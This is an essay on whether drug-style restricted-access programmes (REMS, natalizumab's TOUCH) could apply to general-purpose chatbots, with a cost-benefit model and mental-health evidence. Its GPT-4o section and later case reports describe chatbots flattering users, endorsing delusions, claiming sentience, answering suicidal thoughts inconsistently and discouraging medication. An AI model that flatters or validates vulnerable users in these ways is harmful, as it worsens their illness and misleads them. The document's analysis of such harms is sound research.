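# Restricted access as a middle option for AI that seriously harms some users: lessons from drug regulation

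## Withdrawal, restriction and open release: the background

Some products help most of their users a great deal but seriously harm a few. The antipsychotic drug clozapine, for example, helps people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped, and it reduces suicidal behaviour among them. But in a small number of patients it causes severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. For a regulator or company responsible for such a product, the most obvious choices are open release and withdrawal. Open release lets anyone use the product, subject only to ordinary terms and warnings, and leaves a few users seriously harmed while the rest benefit. Withdrawal protects those few by taking the product away from everyone, including people who have no alternative.

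Drug regulators developed an option between withdrawal and open release. In a restricted programme, the product stays available, but only under enforced conditions on who uses it or how. For example, the doctor may have to hold a certificate, or the patient may need a blood test before each refill. The main American form is the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require in addition to a drug's label.

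General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are conversational AI systems not sold for any single use, now pose a roughly similar problem. Millions of people benefit from them, but lawsuits allege that they contributed to some users' suicides. Whether restricted access, the drug regulators' middle option, would work for chatbots depends a good deal on how it works for drugs.

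### How US drug law acquired a middle option

FDA calls a product safe when its risks are acceptable given the expected benefit, the population that will take it and the alternatives they have, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The same drug can therefore be safe for some patients and unsafe for others. A regulator who can control which patients get a drug, and what happens while they take it, can shift the balance between its risks and benefits without changing the drug itself.

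Companies ran programmes of this kind well before Congress legislated for them. The programme for clozapine dates from 1989 and relied on regular blood counts (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, *REMS Logic Model*, 2025). The iPLEDGE programme for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, started in 2005 and became a REMS in 2010 (Pharmacally, *What's New in the FDA's iPLEDGE REMS Update for Isotretinoin*, 2026). Also in 2005, FDA issued guidance on "risk minimization action plans", in which a company set out safety goals for a risky drug and the tools it would use to meet them. The guidance was not binding, and FDA had most of its leverage before approval, when it could still refuse the drug.

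That weakness became a political problem when several approved drugs turned out to cause deadly side effects. Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation*, give those widely reported cases as the reason Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. From March 2008, the Act let FDA require a REMS when it approves a drug, or later if new safety information comes in. A commentator quoted by RAPS credits the change with replacing FDA's "binary" decisions, on the market or off it, with graded controls that the agency can adjust as evidence arrives.

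### The legal test and the duty to limit burdens

The rules are now in the U.S. Code's section *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (REMS). To require a REMS, FDA must determine that the programme is necessary for the drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. It must consider how many people will probably use the drug, how serious their disease is, how much the drug is expected to help, how long treatment lasts, how serious the side effects are and how often they occur in that population without the drug, and whether the active ingredient is new. The lightest REMS is little more than a timetable for assessing the programme, perhaps with a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors.

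FDA must meet stricter conditions to impose the enforceable controls, which the statute calls "elements to assure safe use" (safe-use elements for short). There must be proof that the drug works. The controls must target a specific serious risk listed on the drug's label, such as death, hospital admission, lasting incapacity or a birth defect. The drug must also be one that FDA could not approve, or would withdraw, without the controls. If the drug is already on sale without them, FDA must also find that leaflets and letters are not enough.

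This last test matters for anyone who wants to borrow the approach. By law, FDA may require a programme with safe-use elements only for a drug that it would otherwise reject or withdraw.

Congress also worried that safe-use elements would shut out some patients. The elements must be proportionate to the risk and must not unduly burden access, especially for patients who have life-threatening diseases, live in rural or underserved areas, or have functional limitations. As far as practicable, they should match those for similar drugs and fit the way pharmacies already work. Within 30 days of imposing them, FDA must publish its explanation of how they will reduce the risk. The company has to assess the programme at 18 months, at three years and in the seventh year, and FDA can order changes at any time to reduce the burden on the health system.

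Restrictions do burden patients. Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed 63 patients and caregivers about four restricted drugs in 2016 and 2017, and 34 of them (54%) described obstacles unrelated to insurance. One patient could not get infusions without changing doctors because their specialist had not joined the programme. Another needed almost a month to collect the forms and find a certified pharmacy. Many participants also said the programme reassured them. The participants were volunteers, many of them recruited from support groups or Craigslist, so the 54% should not be taken as the rate among patients in general.

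The FDA still adjusts programmes on these grounds. In November 2026 it told the makers of thalidomide and two related cancer drugs, all of which can cause severe birth defects, to lighten their programmes, according to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026). Doctors will be able to let some patients take pregnancy tests at home, and patients will no longer fill in a survey before treatment. Testing will stay as frequent, and pharmacies still may not dispense the drug without a confirmed negative result.

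### The six safe-use elements

The statute allows six kinds of control. Most of the examples below come from a table in *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* (Huynh, Toyserkani and Morrato, 2021), which covers 23 programmes as FDA first approved them. The pregnancy test example comes from the thalidomide rule just described.

1. Prescribers need particular training, experience or certification. Example: brodalumab, a psoriasis drug whose listed risk is suicidal thoughts and behaviour.
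2. Pharmacies, practitioners or clinics that dispense the drug need certification. Example: long-acting buprenorphine for opioid addiction, which is dangerous if patients inject it into a vein.
3. Patients can get the drug only in certain settings, such as hospitals. Example: sufentanil, a powerful opioid for acute pain.
4. Patients get the drug only with documented evidence of safe conditions. Example: thalidomide, with its negative pregnancy test.
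5. Each patient undergoes monitoring. Example: tolvaptan, which slows an inherited kidney disease but can injure the liver.
6. Each patient goes into a registry, a list of everyone exposed to the drug that lets researchers follow what happens to them. Example: inotersen, a drug for a rare nerve disease that can cause bleeding and kidney inflammation.

Programmes usually combine several of these. Among the 23 programmes, 20 required certified dispensers and 18 required trained or certified prescribers, and every programme had at least one of these two requirements. Only six included monitoring as a separate element, and only four included a registry. In practice, the American model relies on gatekeepers, people or bodies whose approval a patient needs before getting the product.

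Such programmes are also rare. Huynh and colleagues report that only about 4% of the drugs FDA approved between 2014 and 2018 carried any REMS. In January 2021, 51 drugs or drug classes had safe-use elements. Using FDA's public dashboard, Toyserkani and colleagues counted 73 REMS active on 15 January 2025, of which 69 (94.5%) had safe-use elements. These figures can't be used to calculate growth, because the earlier one counts drugs and drug classes and the later one counts programmes. According to FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard* page, the agency has approved more than 300 REMS since 2008, so most have ended.

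The total for 2026 will be somewhat different. FDA has since dropped clozapine's programme. It has also dropped those for six cancer treatments that use engineered immune cells, according to RAPS's *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR T therapies*. In May 2026 it removed birth-defect requirements for drugs called endothelin receptor antagonists, according to PharmaNow's *FDA removes ERA embryofetal toxicity REMS requirements post market pregnancy data* (2026). In August it added a programme for iberdomide, a relative of thalidomide. Only four of the 73 programmes lacked safe-use elements, so probably more than nine in ten still have them.

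The European Medicines Agency requires a risk management plan with every application, as *Global Pharmaceutical Regulation* explains, whereas FDA requires a REMS only for certain drugs. Part of each European plan covers risk minimisation, and its controls can resemble those in a REMS.

### Where a chatbot differs from a drug

Much of the debate about dangerous AI concerns harm to other people. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists fake pornography of real people, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons among the risks. Drug programmes mostly address a separate problem, harm to users, including harm from their own misuse of the product. US drug law counts drug abuse and overdose, whether accidental or intentional, as adverse events.

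Misuse and harm to the user call for different checks. A check against misuse protects other people by screening for bad intent in someone who has strong reason to lie. A check for the user's own sake protects the person being checked, who also loses out if it wrongly turns them away.

Even for harm to users, the comparison with drugs is imperfect in several ways. Clozapine tablets of a given strength all contain the same thing, but a chatbot's replies depend on the conversation so far, so two people using the same product can have very different experiences. A clinical psychologist quoted in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) said, "You don't really know exactly how the bot is going to respond." Other companies also modify models, and Williams and colleagues warn that this can weaken safety features, sometimes unintentionally. A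 control that suits the original chatbot may therefore not suit a modified version.

A general-purpose chatbot also has no approved use. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefit for a particular disease, but people use the same chatbot to debug code, plan a funeral, or have company when nobody else is awake, so there is no single benefit to weigh against its risks.

Dose is also harder to define for a chatbot than for a drug. The sight loss caused by the epilepsy drug vigabatrin becomes more likely with higher doses and longer exposure, so doctors can measure and limit both. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be minutes or messages, which a company can count easily, but those counts would not distinguish an hour spent discussing recipes from an hour spent discussing wanting to die.

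Chatbots also have no prescriber or pharmacist to control access. People sign up themselves, often without telling anyone. This may be the hardest gap to fill, because the 23 American programmes relied heavily on doctors and pharmacies. Restricting access to a chatbot would require creating a gatekeeper or finding a control that works without one.

Model updates make chatbots harder to evaluate. REMS assessments are due after 18 months and three years. By then, a chatbot company may have replaced its model several times, and findings about the old model may not hold for the new one. Even medical AI with a defined purpose has a similar problem. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw et al., 2026) argues that such AI needs continuing surveillance after launch because clinical practice and patient populations keep changing.

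Some of the differences between drugs and AI favor restriction. A drug company doesn't see patients take its pills, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers handles every message. It can keep records of use, similar to a patient registry, though these raise serious privacy problems. It can also change the product for all its users within hours. It loses most of that control once it publishes the model's weights, the numerical files that let anyone run a copy.

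### Supplements, primary care and other rival models

Some researchers use the drug comparison for limited purposes. Williams and colleagues, for instance, use the regulation of generic and altered drugs as a case study for AI models that other developers modify, along with aircraft modifications and controls on chemicals and food. Others doubt that drugs are the right place to start. One health policy professor told Cooper and colleagues that it was hard to believe the public would see harm from a chatbot the same way as harm from a bad medicine.

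That remark comes from the most detailed study of the alternatives. Cooper and colleagues interviewed 24 experts in technology, policy and clinical care and read more than 100 US policy documents. They asked what responsible design would mean for AI tools that people use for their mental well-being without a clinician, and arrived at four models that differ in what the maker promises.

| Model | What the maker promises | Risks the experts ranked highest |
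|---|---|---|
| Nutritional supplement | General improvement, with little or no guarantee | Users neglect clinical care, self-care or other people |
| Yoga instructor | The same, though good or bad delivery changes the effect | The same |
| Over-the-counter drug | Relief of a specific condition | Danger, ineffectiveness, unequal access |
| Primary care provider | Relief of a specific condition, or referral to someone who can help | The same as for an over-the-counter drug |

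A general-purpose chatbot looks most like the supplement or the yoga instructor, since its maker guarantees no health benefit. But regulation of that kind relies on honest information and leaves adults responsible for their own choices. One expert had little concern about people talking to a therapy chatbot, except for someone who "really should talk to a psychiatrist". A label does not stop such a person from using the chatbot, and several interviewees from industry pointed out that a company loses money by turning unsuitable users away. The primary care model serves these users better because it includes a duty to refer them, and the clinicians in the study called suicide risk assessment and referral non-negotiable. But it depends on the maker having accepted responsibility for treatment, which the makers of general-purpose chatbots have not done.

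None of the four models covers a product that is very valuable to many people and deadly to a few. Cooper and colleagues asked their experts separately about such a case: a therapy chatbot that, like a breakthrough drug, could cure a severe and otherwise untreatable mental illness but carried life-and-death risks for a small subset of users. Some experts thought releasing it could be responsible, while others had serious reservations.

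In 2007, Congress decided to allow drugs that seriously harm some users under controls, but only once they are proven to work. Chatbots are far from meeting that condition. Cooper and colleagues found few AI well-being tools that had been tested as whole products in randomised trials, and the experts placed ordinary ChatGPT, when used to unwind, among the tools with no stated mechanism of benefit.

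## Deciding whether restriction beats withdrawal or open release

Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis (MS) sold as Tysabri, went from ordinary prescription sale to withdrawal to a restricted programme in under two years. The FDA chose among these options knowing very little about the danger. Nearly twenty years of follow-up now give some idea of how the choice turned out.

### Natalizumab's withdrawal and return

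In November 2004, the FDA approved natalizumab, a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis (MS), based on one year of trial data. It looked much stronger than the only other treatments, interferon and glatiramer acetate. Compared with placebo, it cut relapses by about 68% and the worsening of disability by 42% (*Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk*, a talk by Temple, a senior FDA official, 2014). By the time of approval, about 1,100 MS patients had taken it for at least a year, and none had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), the side effect that soon led to its withdrawal (Jones and Katz, *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*).

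PML is a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. The JC virus, which causes it, lives harmlessly in most adults but becomes dangerous when the immune system is weak. Natalizumab treats MS by keeping immune cells from entering the brain and attacking nerve tissue, but this probably also allows the virus to cause PML.

In February 2005, FDA received reports of two cases of PML, a rare brain infection, in patients who had taken natalizumab with interferon for more than two years in a trial. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, suspended sales, and all trials stopped. The company then reviewed its trial patients and confirmed a third case, in someone with Crohn's disease, bringing the total to 3 in about 3,000 patients. Two of the three died.

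With only three cases, a standard calculation gives a plausible range for the risk of roughly 0.2 to 3 per 1,000, and even that assumes future patients would resemble those in the trials. Nobody knew whether natalizumab was safer without interferon, or whether the risk would keep rising after two years.

FDA put the question to its advisory committee in March 2006. CBS News reported that dozens of tearful patients asked to be allowed to choose for themselves. The family of a woman who had died warned the committee about the drug, according to the Los Angeles Times (2006). Temple recalled that the patients were well aware of the lethal risk and still strongly favoured bringing natalizumab back. The patients who travelled to the hearing were unlikely to be a random sample, since those who had done well on the drug had the most reason to come. But they could tell the committee how much risk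 a person with MS would accept to slow the disease, which the trials had not measured.

The committee voted unanimously for natalizumab's return but split on whether patients should have to try another treatment first. On 5 June 2006 the FDA allowed the drug back on sale for relapsing MS. Patients were to take it without other immune drugs, and generally only after an alternative had failed.

### What TOUCH requires

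The condition for the return was a restricted programme called TOUCH. It predates the REMS law and later became a REMS. Its main steps, as Jones and Katz and FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* describe them, are these:

1. The prescriber, the patient, the infusion centre and the pharmacy all enrol. Doctor and patient sign a form recording that they have discussed the risk.
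2. The patient has a brain scan before treatment, so that doctors can later tell PML from a worsening of MS.
3. Before every infusion, the patient gets a leaflet and the centre completes a checklist that covers new symptoms and other immune drugs. A worrying answer stops the infusion unless the prescriber gives specific permission.
4. The centre sends the checklist to the company. If it does not arrive, the company, with some allowances, ships no more of the drug for that patient.
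5. The doctor examines the patient after three months, after six months and every six months from then on, and has to renew the authorisation every six months.

The fourth step gives the programme its force. A clinic that skips the paperwork runs out of the drug.

Compliance was very high at first. *TYSABRI (natalizumab) Risk Management Plan*, a Biogen presentation by Bozic, reported that the company had received 99.9% of 38,898 checklists by May 2007. It also reported drawbacks. Large centres used natalizumab more than small practices did, many doctors said the paperwork might keep patients from getting the drug, and 77% of patients did not understand its benefit. Biogen had a commercial interest in lighter rules, so its account of the burden should be read with some caution, although Sarpatwari and colleagues found similar obstacles in patient interviews about other drugs.

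In 2006, TOUCH had no good way to identify the patients in danger. It could exclude people who had weakened immune systems or took other immune drugs, but FDA told the public, "No one can predict who will get PML."

### How follow-up changed the risk estimates

The first new cases came in 2008, in two European patients who were taking natalizumab on its own. They showed that PML could occur without combining drugs, contrary to earlier hopes. TOUCH did not cover Europe, so these cases came to light through ordinary reporting.

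TOUCH did better at turning cases into rates. Most drug safety reporting collects cases without a reliable count of how many people took the drug, or for how long. *Changes in the Incidence of PML in Tysabri-treated Patients* (Hughes, 2011) explained that TOUCH gave FDA both. According to the 2006 label, the risk could not be estimated precisely. By April 2011 the label listed rates of 0.3 cases per 1,000 patients for up to 24 infusions and 1.5 per 1,000 for the next 12, along with a warning that earlier treatment with immunosuppressants raised the risk. In January 2012 FDA added a third risk factor, antibodies to the JC virus, which indicate past infection.

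Together, the three factors separate patients into groups with very different risks. The current US label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 for people without antibodies. The estimates below are for people with antibodies, per 1,000 patients. The earlier figures are Temple's for September 2013.

| Months of treatment | No earlier immunosuppressant, 2013 | Same group, 2025 label | Earlier immunosuppressant, 2013 | Same group, 2025 label |
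|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | under 1 | under 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25–48 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 6 |
| 49–72 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 73–96 | no estimate | 2 | no estimate | 6 |

The 2025 estimates are based on about 100,000 US patients. They may describe a different population from the earlier estimates, so their lower numbers do not prove that the drug became safer. But in 2006 every patient had the same rough estimate of 1 in 1,000, and now a patient and doctor can see whether the risk is a tenth of that or several times higher.

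### Did TOUCH prevent PML or mainly measure it?

Jones and Katz ended their talk on the TOUCH programme by asking, "Does it really help?" The question is still hard to answer because every American patient since 2006 has been in the programme, so there is no comparison group.

Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri Presented at CMSC* (2024) reports that cumulative American incidence, in cases per 1,000 people treated, rose from 0.27 in 2009 to 2.25 in 2015, then stayed flat, at 2.11 in 2023. These figures don't show whether TOUCH worked, because more patients were passing the two-year mark each year during the rise, and the programme was running both then and when incidence levelled off. The researchers, from Biogen and a statistics company, credit the levelling off to better sorting of patients by risk.

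The best evidence for sorting patients by risk comes from France, where TOUCH did not apply. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy Incidence and Risk Stratification Among Natalizumab Users in France* (2020) followed 6,318 patients, 45 of whom developed PML. Incidence per year of treatment rose by 45.3% a year until 2013, when new recommendations on limiting the risk were introduced, then fell by 23.0% a year until 2016. The estimated fall rests on few cases, and the plausible range is 3% to 39% a year. But the timing is consistent with sorting having caused it, and counting cases per year of treatment avoids some of the problems with cumulative figures. If sorting did cause the fall, French neurologists achieved it without the checklists and controlled shipments used in the United States.

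Werner and Huang (2016), however, in *Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus*, saw only a modest reduction in PML over nearly four years of antibody testing, although 96% of the PML cases in controlled studies had arisen in patients with higher antibody levels. A Biogen team, Campagnolo, Dong and colleagues (2016), replied with data from a longer period in *Statistical analysis of PML incidences of natalizumab-treated patients from 2009 to 2016*. They found that cumulative incidence was still rising after September 2013, but at less than half the earlier pace, and said they could not assign a cause. Some patients who tested positive probably stayed on the drug, since MS can flare up when treatment stops.

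TOUCH could also halt an infusion over a missing checklist but not over a missing antibody test, which checked for the strongest known warning sign and was where the programme might have done most good. Avasarala (2016), an MS specialist, complained in *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* that the programme asked doctors for each patient's antibody status every six months but did not make them order the test. Avasarala had seen untested patients stay enrolled.

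Two findings count in TOUCH's favour. First, *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) puts the worldwide incidence of PML at 3.43 per 1,000 in February 2024, well above the American figure of about 2.1. TOUCH may partly explain the difference, but so may differences between countries in how common the virus is, how long people stay on the drug and what they took before. Second, *Reduced Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) with Natalizumab Extended Interval Dosing* (Zhovtis Ryerson, Foley and colleagues, 2024) used TOUCH's records to compare antibody-positive patients on the standard four-week schedule with others who waited longer between infusions. Longer intervals were associated with an 81% to 97% lower risk of PML, depending on how the researchers defined them. The schedules weren't assigned at random,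 so differences between the patients may account for some of the reduction. Still, it's hard to see how anyone would have found this effect on so rare a disease without a registry.

TOUCH seems more useful for measuring PML than for blocking it directly. It probably prevented some cases indirectly, by helping doctors learn whom to treat and how. FDA still uses it for measurement. In July 2026, the agency approved a new reporting timetable for a competing version of natalizumab, to support accurate PML counts across all natalizumab products (FDA's *BLA 761322/S-008 Supplement Approval*).

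### Alosetron, the earlier return

Natalizumab was only the second prescription drug to return to the American market after a safety withdrawal, CBS News reported. The first was alosetron, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome. FDA approved it in February 2000, and the manufacturer withdrew it that November. By March 2002, FDA had received 84 reports of ischemic colitis, in which the bowel loses blood supply, and 113 reports of serious complications of constipation. Each group included two deaths. An unusually large number of patients asked for the drug, and it returned in 2002 under restrictions.

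The consumer group Public Citizen had opposed alosetron's return. Its *Letter on Dangers of Alosetron (Lotronex)* quoted an analysis's conclusion that restricted distribution "will only decrease the number of patients exposed", without making the drug safer for those who took it. Few patients used alosetron after its return. According to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*, FDA removed the REMS in 2023, after later studies found a better safety record than first expected. Access may therefore have been tighter than necessary for two decades.

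The objection that Public Citizen quoted applies to any restricted programme, and a little algebra shows how much depends on it.

### A rule for comparing the three options

Take everyone who would use the product under open release, and average over them. Let *B* be the mean benefit per user, *p* the chance of serious harm and *H* the size of that harm, in the same units as *B*. If withdrawal counts as zero, open release is worth

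*B* − *pH*.

A restricted programme keeps a share *k* of the benefit and leaves a share *r* of the harm. It also imposes a burden *c* in time, money and lost privacy. It is worth

*kB* − *rpH* − *c*.

A burden that makes someone give up on the product lowers *k*, while a burden that people put up with belongs in *c*. Comparing the two expressions gives two tests:

- Restriction beats open release when (1 − *r*)*pH* > (1 − *k*)*B* + *c*. The harm it prevents has to exceed the benefit it destroys plus the burden.
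- Restriction beats withdrawal when *kB* > *rpH* + *c*. The benefit it keeps has to exceed the remaining harm plus the burden.

In this invented example, the mean benefit is 100 points and serious harm is as bad as losing 40,000 points. A restricted-access programme keeps 80% of the benefit, leaves 40% of the harm and takes a further 5 points from each user on average. Only the chance of harm varies below.

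| Chance of serious harm | Open release | Restricted programme | Withdrawal | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 59 | 0 | Open release, barely |
| 2 in 1,000 | 20 | 43 | 0 | Restricted programme |
| 5 in 1,000 | −100 | −5 | 0 | Withdrawal, barely |

In the middle row, open release gives 100 − 80 = 20, and the programme gives 80 − 32 − 5 = 43. With these values, restriction is the best choice when the risk is between about 1.0 and 4.7 per 1,000. The plausible range for natalizumab in 2006 was 0.2 to 3, so a regulator with this programme and these values could have been fairly confident that restriction was better than withdrawal, but not sure that it was better than open release.

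Public Citizen's objection is, in effect, that *r* equals *k*. If a programme turns away a fifth of users more or less at random, it loses a fifth of the benefit and a fifth of the harm. It is then worth *k*(*B* − *pH*) − *c*, which can never beat both alternatives, because open release is better if the product does more good than harm and withdrawal is better if it does more harm than good. A restricted programme can beat both only when *r* is smaller than *k*, meaning that it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. It can do this by finding the people at high risk, making use safer for those who stay, catching harm early, or reserving the product for those who gain most from it. Natalizumab's antibody test is an example of the first, since the risk without antibodies is a small fraction of the risk with them.

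The rule puts no value on learning, which may have been the main thing TOUCH produced. A programme with a poor *r* in its first year may be worth running if its records lead to a much better one in the fifth. The rule also adds up gains and losses across people, so enough small benefits can outweigh a death. Many people will reject that. One partial answer, suggested by the natalizumab hearing, is that the people who bore the risk knew about it and stood to gain. Somebody also has to choose *H*, and after five years of data on natalizumab, Hughes still listed "What is an acceptable level of risk?" among FDA's unanswered questions.

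### Why withdrawal is rarely worth zero

People who lose a product usually switch to something else, so setting the value of withdrawal at zero leaves out the benefits and harms of the replacement. An MS patient who could not get natalizumab in 2006 could still take interferon. By 2014, Temple noted, there were also three fairly well-tolerated oral drugs, so fewer people would need to accept the risk of PML. These alternatives weakened the case for keeping natalizumab on sale, even though the drug itself had not changed.

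Call the net value of the substitute *w*. Withdrawal is then worth *w*, and a restricted programme gains *w* for each person it turns away. Suppose the programme in the example turns away a fifth of users. If the substitute is worth 60 points, at a risk of 2 in 1,000 withdrawal scores 60 and the programme scores 43 + 12 = 55, so withdrawal is now the better choice. If the substitute instead does 20 points of net harm, at a risk of 5 in 1,000 withdrawal scores −20 and the programme scores −5 − 4 = −9. Restriction is now the least bad choice, although the simple rule favoured withdrawal.

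So a decision about one product needs evidence about the alternatives its users might switch to. Bozic worried that one-sided warnings about natalizumab might push patients toward unproven MS treatments. Substitution could be the most important factor for chatbots, because users can switch to another one in a few taps.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

The closest chatbot parallel to natalizumab is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which powered ChatGPT for over a year. In late April 2025 an update made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed what they said, even when they described delusions or dangerous plans. OpenAI reversed the update within days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested at once, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they said they had lost a friend.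 Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some users objected again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only around 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI over his suicide, and seven more suits followed in November, several of them over deaths. The plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o encouraged suicidal or delusional thinking. OpenAI has denied being to blame for the boy's death.

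OpenAI described the first removal as a simplification and the second as the end of a little-used model, and presented neither as a safety withdrawal. But both removals had the same effect on users as a withdrawal, and when OpenAI brought the product back in August 2025, it restricted who could have it, so the rule can be applied to both.

Charging for access is a poor safety control because it reduces the number of people exposed without identifying those in danger. Critics found the same fault in alosetron's programme. Charging may even be worse than restricting access at random, because someone deeply attached to GPT-4o had more reason to pay for it than a casual user did. In that case *r* would be larger than *k*. OpenAI added a more promising measure in September 2025, when ChatGPT began to pass some emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model, even if the user had picked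 GPT-4o. This restricts access only at risky moments and preserves the rest of the benefit, though some users resented the switch.

The chance of harm, *p*, is much harder to estimate for chatbots than it was for natalizumab. Doctors had never linked PML with MS before, so three cases were enough to implicate the drug, and Biogen could check its trial patients for more. Suicide, however, is common among people who have never used a chatbot. A lawsuit can set out one person's conversations in detail, but a handful of lawsuits isn't enough to estimate the rate of harm or how many of the deaths involved would have happened anyway.

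The users' protests are evidence about *B*, as the patients' testimony was in 2006, but they are harder to interpret. A model that flatters people may produce the attachment that makes them defend it, whereas natalizumab did not make patients want the drug. The protests should not be dismissed, because a lonely person who reports that GPT-4o helped them through a bad year may be right, and the loss may be serious. But the strength of the protest alone does not show which users the model helped and which it was harming.

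The remaining factor, the substitute, is probably decisive. Anyone who lost GPT-4o could use its successor in the same app. For people who wanted help with code or letters, *w* was probably close to what they had before, or higher, so they lost little when GPT-4o was retired. For the attached minority it could have been much lower, and even negative if they went through something like a bereavement or moved to a companion chatbot with weaker safeguards. On this reading, the retirement was reasonable for most users, and the best use of a restricted programme would have been to extend access temporarily for the attached minority only, with safeguards and follow-up, while they moved to something else. Two weeks' notice is a short time for that, and a company that doesn't track the people it cuts off can't learn whether they came to harm.

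## Who is harmed by general-purpose chatbots and who benefits

A regulator applying the rule to a chatbot would need to know how often the chatbot seriously harms someone, and whether the people it harms differ from the people it helps. Nobody knows either precisely. Research on harm has focused on suicide and self-harm, delusions, mania (a state of extreme energy and confidence with little sleep) and emotional dependence. Research on benefit includes better experiments, but most of them tested products other than general-purpose chatbots, on people who were less ill.

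### Lawsuits, press reports and clinical cases

The lawsuits over GPT-4o drew attention to suicide. Press reports and clinicians have also described delusions that grow in conversation with chatbots, often called "AI psychosis". *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) treats the term as a provisional description, not a diagnosis. It describes a man with no psychiatric history who had used ChatGPT for his son's school assignment. Over three weeks he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, grew paranoid and could not sleep.

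Cases like this can show what the chatbot replied and what the person did next, but not how common the outcome is, because reporters and lawyers look for the worst cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) cites a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which adolescents suffered a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes. This may be because adolescents are in more danger or because their deaths get more coverage.

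Clinical reports also include the patient's medical history, which often suggests other causes. Pierre and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic before and came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chatbot reassured her that she was not crazy. But she had also gone about two nights without sleep, was taking prescribed stimulants and had a history of depression and anxiety.

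Drug safety reviewers ask whether a side effect goes away when the patient stops the drug and comes back when they restart it. Abesadze and colleagues report that a woman's symptoms came back while she was using a chatbot, but by then she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication, so the relapse is weak evidence that the chatbot caused her symptoms.

The same difficulty arises in two more cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She reached hospital with delusions of grandeur, but also with a fever and fluctuating confusion, which can point to a physical illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), the chatbot backed a man's delusions and contradicted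 medical advice, but the doctors attributed his mania to drugs.

It is hard to know where a delusion came from, but harm is easier to trace when a patient skips medication, because that is a specific act with known consequences. A 19-year-old in his first psychotic episode was afraid of his medication, and his chatbot told him that "all chemicals are poisons". He stopped taking the pills, so he seemed not to respond to treatment. He improved once doctors gave him a long-acting injection and helped him rebuild contact with other people.

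Abesadze and colleagues also summarise a study of chat logs from people who had fallen into delusional spirals. The logs contained 391,562 messages, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o. The chatbots flattered users persistently, misrepresented themselves as sentient and responded inconsistently to suicidal thoughts. One participant died by suicide. Since the study was a case series, it can't show how these logs differ from those of heavy users who stayed well.

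### Searches of hospital records

When researchers search the notes of a whole health service, they know how many patients the cases came from. A Danish search found 38 psychiatric patients whose notes described harmful chatbot use, most often involving delusions, suicidality or self-harm. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. They looked for AI-related words in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, and two raters read the matches. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, or 0.013% of the 215,712.

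Seventeen of those 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. But doctors may also ask more about recent events when someone first becomes psychotic, and so record more chatbot use. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. It seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3.

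The true rate among these patients is probably well above 0.013%, because that figure includes only cases where someone mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. The notes also don't prove that the chatbot caused the worsening.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

The main company estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The numbers of people in the table are OpenAI's percentages multiplied by 800 million weekly users, the figure given in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

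| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Researchers were still citing these estimates in October 2026. Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI also warns that its detection produces false positives and that, because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can shift the numbers a lot.

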